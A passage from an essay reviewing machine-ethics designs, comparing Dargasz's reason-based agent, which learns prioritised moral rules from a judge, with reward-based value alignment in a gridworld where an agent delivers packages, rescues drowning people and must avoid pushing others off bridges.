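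Dargasz changes this scheme in two ways. First, rule 1 leads to "do not push anybody off the bridge" instead of "wait". Second, Dargasz separates moral constraints, such as not pushing, from moral goals, such as rescuing. The agent can usually comply with a constraint in several ways. When it has a goal, a neural network trained to achieve that goal as quickly as possible takes control, and only the action the network chooses counts as complying.

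As a result, whether the agent infers a conflict between two obligations may depend on how the network was trained. In *q* both routes to the drowning person are equally short. If the rescue network happens to select the step south, the agent finds no action that both follows the network and avoids a push. It infers a conflict, gives priority to the rescue and pushes the person off the bridge, although the step west would have satisfied both obligations. In Baum and colleagues' version, the list of actions that begin a rescue includes both steps, so the agent finds the harmless step west.

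### Learning from a moral judge

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a *moral judge*. The judge sees the state, the labels and the agent's action. If the action was acceptable, the judge does nothing. Otherwise it returns the obligation the agent violated and the reason for that obligation. For example, if the agent ignores somebody in the water, the judge returns the obligation "rescue" and the reason *D*.

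The agent then adds the rule *D* → rescue, if it does not already have it, and ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it had chosen. If the agent had both rules without a priority and chose to wait in *p*, the feedback would put rule 2 above rule 1. If it chose the rescue, the judge would not object and the agent would learn nothing. The chance that it has still not learned the priority after five such choices is 1 in 32.

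The agent can also learn more from this update than the judge meant. Suppose an agent that knows only rule 1 stands idle in *q*. The judge tells it to rescue the person because they are drowning. The agent adds rule 2 and ranks it above rule 1, although the two obligations are compatible in *q* and the judge did not say which matters more.

Baum and colleagues chose the format because people naturally criticise an action by giving a reason. However, their feedback may be inconsistent. If one person ranks rescuing above waiting and another does the opposite, each rule ends up above the other, so in *p* each would defeat the other and the agent would derive neither obligation. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future work and propose using an automated judge with fixed, consistent rules for the first tests.

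The agent's reasoning is also no better than the judge's. Dargasz acknowledges that nobody can say conclusively which reasoning is sound without knowing the correct moral theory, and suggests that ethicists could help give feedback. Relying on public opinion would risk an unexamined commitment to moral relativism.

### Obligations as rewards

Many modellers reward the agent for acting well instead of using rules. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) represents a moral value as a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, together with a function that scores how praiseworthy or blameworthy each action is, from −1 to 1. The representation needs both because some actions, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory.

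They turn these into a reward. The agent gets −1 for each norm it violates and a positive reward for each praiseworthy action. It gets nothing for actions that are blameworthy but permitted. An *ethical* policy never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible, and an *ethical-optimal* policy is whichever ethical policy does best at the agent's own task. The agent then learns from a single total,

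*R* = *R*_task + *w* × *R*_ethical,

where the weight *w* has to be large enough that every policy with the highest total is ethical-optimal.

In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit somebody, or take it to a bin. Each step gives a reward of −1, and using the bin gives an ethical reward of 1. If the detour to the bin took three extra steps, and later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, *w*, the weight on the ethical reward, would have to be more than 3 for the agent to prefer the bin.

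Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that an ethical policy exists, and they set moral dilemmas aside. They follow Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments for every solution, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. The assumption would fail in the bridge world if the agent could reach a drowning person in time only by pushing somebody else in, because no policy would both respect the ban on pushing and collect the reward for the rescue. The agent's choice would then depend on the size of the rewards.

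### Reasons and rewards compared

Dargasz built a reason-based agent and compared it with one trained by this method. The first test used a seven-by-seven grid. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the southern shore until reaching a dangerous spot and falling in. Neither agent could see how long a person in the water had left.

The reason-based agent has three networks, one for deliveries, one for rescues and one that predicts which step would push somebody off the bridge. Dargasz trained the first two for 3,000 episodes each and the third on 30,000 random positions. An automated judge then gave feedback for 100 episodes and taught the agent both rules, with rescuing ranked first. The reward-trained agent has a single network, which Dargasz trained for 30,000 episodes. Each agent then ran 1,000 test episodes:

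| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which somebody fell or was pushed in | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 episodes and also pushed people 44 times. It pushed people only when its rules gave priority to a rescue.

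On these figures, the reward-trained agent did better. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the second person would fall in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent made fewer rescues because it carried on with its delivery until *D* was true, and often finished before anyone fell in.

Dargasz regards what the reward-trained agent learned as *overfitting*, meaning that it relied on accidents of one simulation that would not hold elsewhere. This is convincing about the place where the person falls, but less so about waiting, since an agent should save one person without pushing another if it can, and this agent could.

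A second experiment made the outcomes uncertain. A collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time, and a person in the water had a fixed chance of drowning at each step. Dargasz started the reason-based agent 1,000 times in a state where its obligations conflicted. It hurried to the rescue every time. With a 10 per cent chance of drowning per step, it succeeded in 761 runs and pushed somebody in 456. At 30 per cent, it succeeded in 413 and pushed somebody in 450. These runs could not be compared with Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which requires each action to have a single, predictable result.

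### Altered environments

Dargasz also trained both agents on one map and tested them on a slightly different one. In one pair of maps, the dangerous spot moved from the shore to a bridge. In another, a person permanently blocked the left bridge in the training map and the right bridge in the test map.

| Test without retraining | Agent | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous spot moved | reason-based | 1,000 | 0 | 99 of 396 |
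| Dangerous spot moved | reward-trained | 1,000 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| Blocked bridge changed | reason-based | 1,000 | 438 | – |
| Blocked bridge changed | reward-trained | 477 | 195 | – |

Both agents failed badly. The reason-based agent still had correct labels and rules, but it had not learned what complying with them involved after the environment changed. When the dangerous spot moved, its rescue network kept sending it to the old one. When the blocked bridge changed, it did not detect a conflict, because the network that predicts pushes had never been trained on states with anybody standing on the right bridge.

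The reason-based agent was easier to repair than the reward-trained one. When the dangerous spot moved, Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network. The change of bridge required retraining two networks. After Dargasz retrained the one that predicts pushes, the agent stopped pushing people but made only 586 deliveries, because it kept trying to use the bridge that was now closed to it. It reached 1,000 deliveries after Dargasz also retrained the delivery network with the shield switched on. For the reward-trained agent, Dargasz had to recalculate the ethical weight and retrain the whole network after each change. Dargasz notes that networks trained on a wider range of maps might have handled these changes without retraining.

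On a larger map of nine by nine fields with three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent made every delivery. It also made 568 rescues in the 577 episodes where somebody was in the water. The calculation of the ethical weight was still running after two hours. Even this map is very small, and the network that predicts pushes works only if at most one action in each state is dangerous.

The agent and its judge also differed on what the obligations required. The judge's rules told the agent to stay off a bridge while anyone was on it, but the trained network only avoided stepping onto an occupied field. The judge required people to be rescued in the order they fell in, whereas the rescue network went to the nearest person first. The judge therefore kept faulting the agent even though they had the same reasons and priorities.

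### Moral robustness

Dargasz claims that reason-based agents have an advantage in *moral robustness*. An agent is morally robust if morally significant changes in its behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. In particular, a morally trivial change in the circumstances should not make a morally significant difference to its behaviour.

Requiring similar states to have similar values is more demanding than supervenience, which only requires states that are exactly alike to have the same value. A function can assign a single value to every state and still assign very different values to two states that hardly differ.

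Rewards can produce such jumps. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a drowning and 0.21 for a push, and a collision causes a push half the time. Hurrying across an occupied bridge then has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105, and waiting one step has an expected penalty equal to the chance that the person drowns during that step. The agent waits if the chance is 10 per cent and hurries if it is 11 per cent. Nobody chose the threshold of 10.5 per cent, and it is hard to believe that it matters morally. (These rewards are made up, but Dargasz uses the two percentages to illustrate the point.) An agent that ranks rule 2 above rule 1 hurries in both cases.

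However, the same agent would also hurry if the chance were one in a million. Its behaviour stays the same despite a large moral change in the circumstances, so it meets only part of the definition. Its behaviour can also change abruptly where a label changes. In the first experiment, somebody who reaches the dangerous spot is certain to fall in, yet the agent continues its delivery until they are in the water.

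Explicit priorities do not require Horty's logic. Dargasz describes a *normative supervisor*, designed by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, that uses a logic of obligations and permissions to filter an agent's actions. They tested it on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. Designers can rank the supervisor's rules, which gives it the same advantage over rewards. But they have to write all the rules in advance, whereas Dargasz's agent can learn them from feedback. Dargasz also objects that the supervisor handles only constraints, so it can stop an agent from pushing somebody but can't make the agent rescue them.

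### Consequences and probabilities

The case of a one-in-a-million risk points to a broader objection, which Dargasz accepts: the agent's reasons take no account of how likely an action is to succeed or what else it may cause. Suppose a rescue takes three steps and the person has a chance *r* of drowning at each step. The rescue succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)³, and waiting one step first reduces this to (1 − *r*)⁴. Hurrying therefore adds *r*(1 − *r*)³ to the chance of success:

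| Chance of drowning per step | 1% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from hurrying | 1.0% | 7.3% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

The rule gives the same answer in every column, and in each one hurrying has a 50 per cent chance of putting a second person in the water. Hurrying may or may not be worth that risk at 30 per cent, but it looks like a terrible choice at 1 per cent, where the person can easily wait, and at 90 per cent, where they will almost certainly drown anyway.

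Dargasz responds that the judge in the experiments did not know these probabilities, and that ranking rescue first is reasonable for someone who doesn't. But a real drowning person who is thrashing about probably has less time than one who is calm, and Dargasz agrees that such evidence can matter morally. A fixed ranking cannot take this evidence into account, and is open to the charge of fanaticism that critics bring against strict moral rules, such as a ban on torture that holds even when torture would save thousands of lives.

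Horty's framework also includes *variable priority* theories, in which reasons can change the order of the rules. A label for "the person in the water is calm" could put rule 1 first. Someone would still have to decide how calm the person must be, but a judge could make that decision openly instead of letting the sizes of the rewards determine it.

Moral obligations take priority over the delivery just as strictly. In another of Dargasz's maps, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning, and a slightly longer route to them would let the agent deliver its package on the way. Both agents took the shorter route. Dargasz thinks the longer one may well be acceptable, given that the agent's main purpose is to deliver packages.

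### What a reward can explain

Knoks and Slavkovik object that a single reward allows only one respect in which an action can be good or bad. This objection also applies if we treat rewards as reasons. They add that reasons seem to be of different kinds, such as promises and harms, whereas rewards are numbers that we can always add together. Giving morality a separate reward function keeps it apart from the agent's other goals, but still allows only one kind of moral reason.

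Knoks and Slavkovik also want an agent's decisions to be explainable. "It maximised the reward" explains very little, and we would expect more from a machine than from a person who says "I thought it was the right thing to do". They therefore welcome designs that promise to explain and justify overall verdicts by the considerations that contribute to them, such as reasons.

By that standard, a default theory has a clear advantage because it records both the reasons and which of them took priority. This record explains the obligation, but not every step the agent takes to fulfil it. The only explanation for why Dargasz's agent stepped south in *q*, when it could have stepped west, is that a network trained on rewards ranked that step higher.
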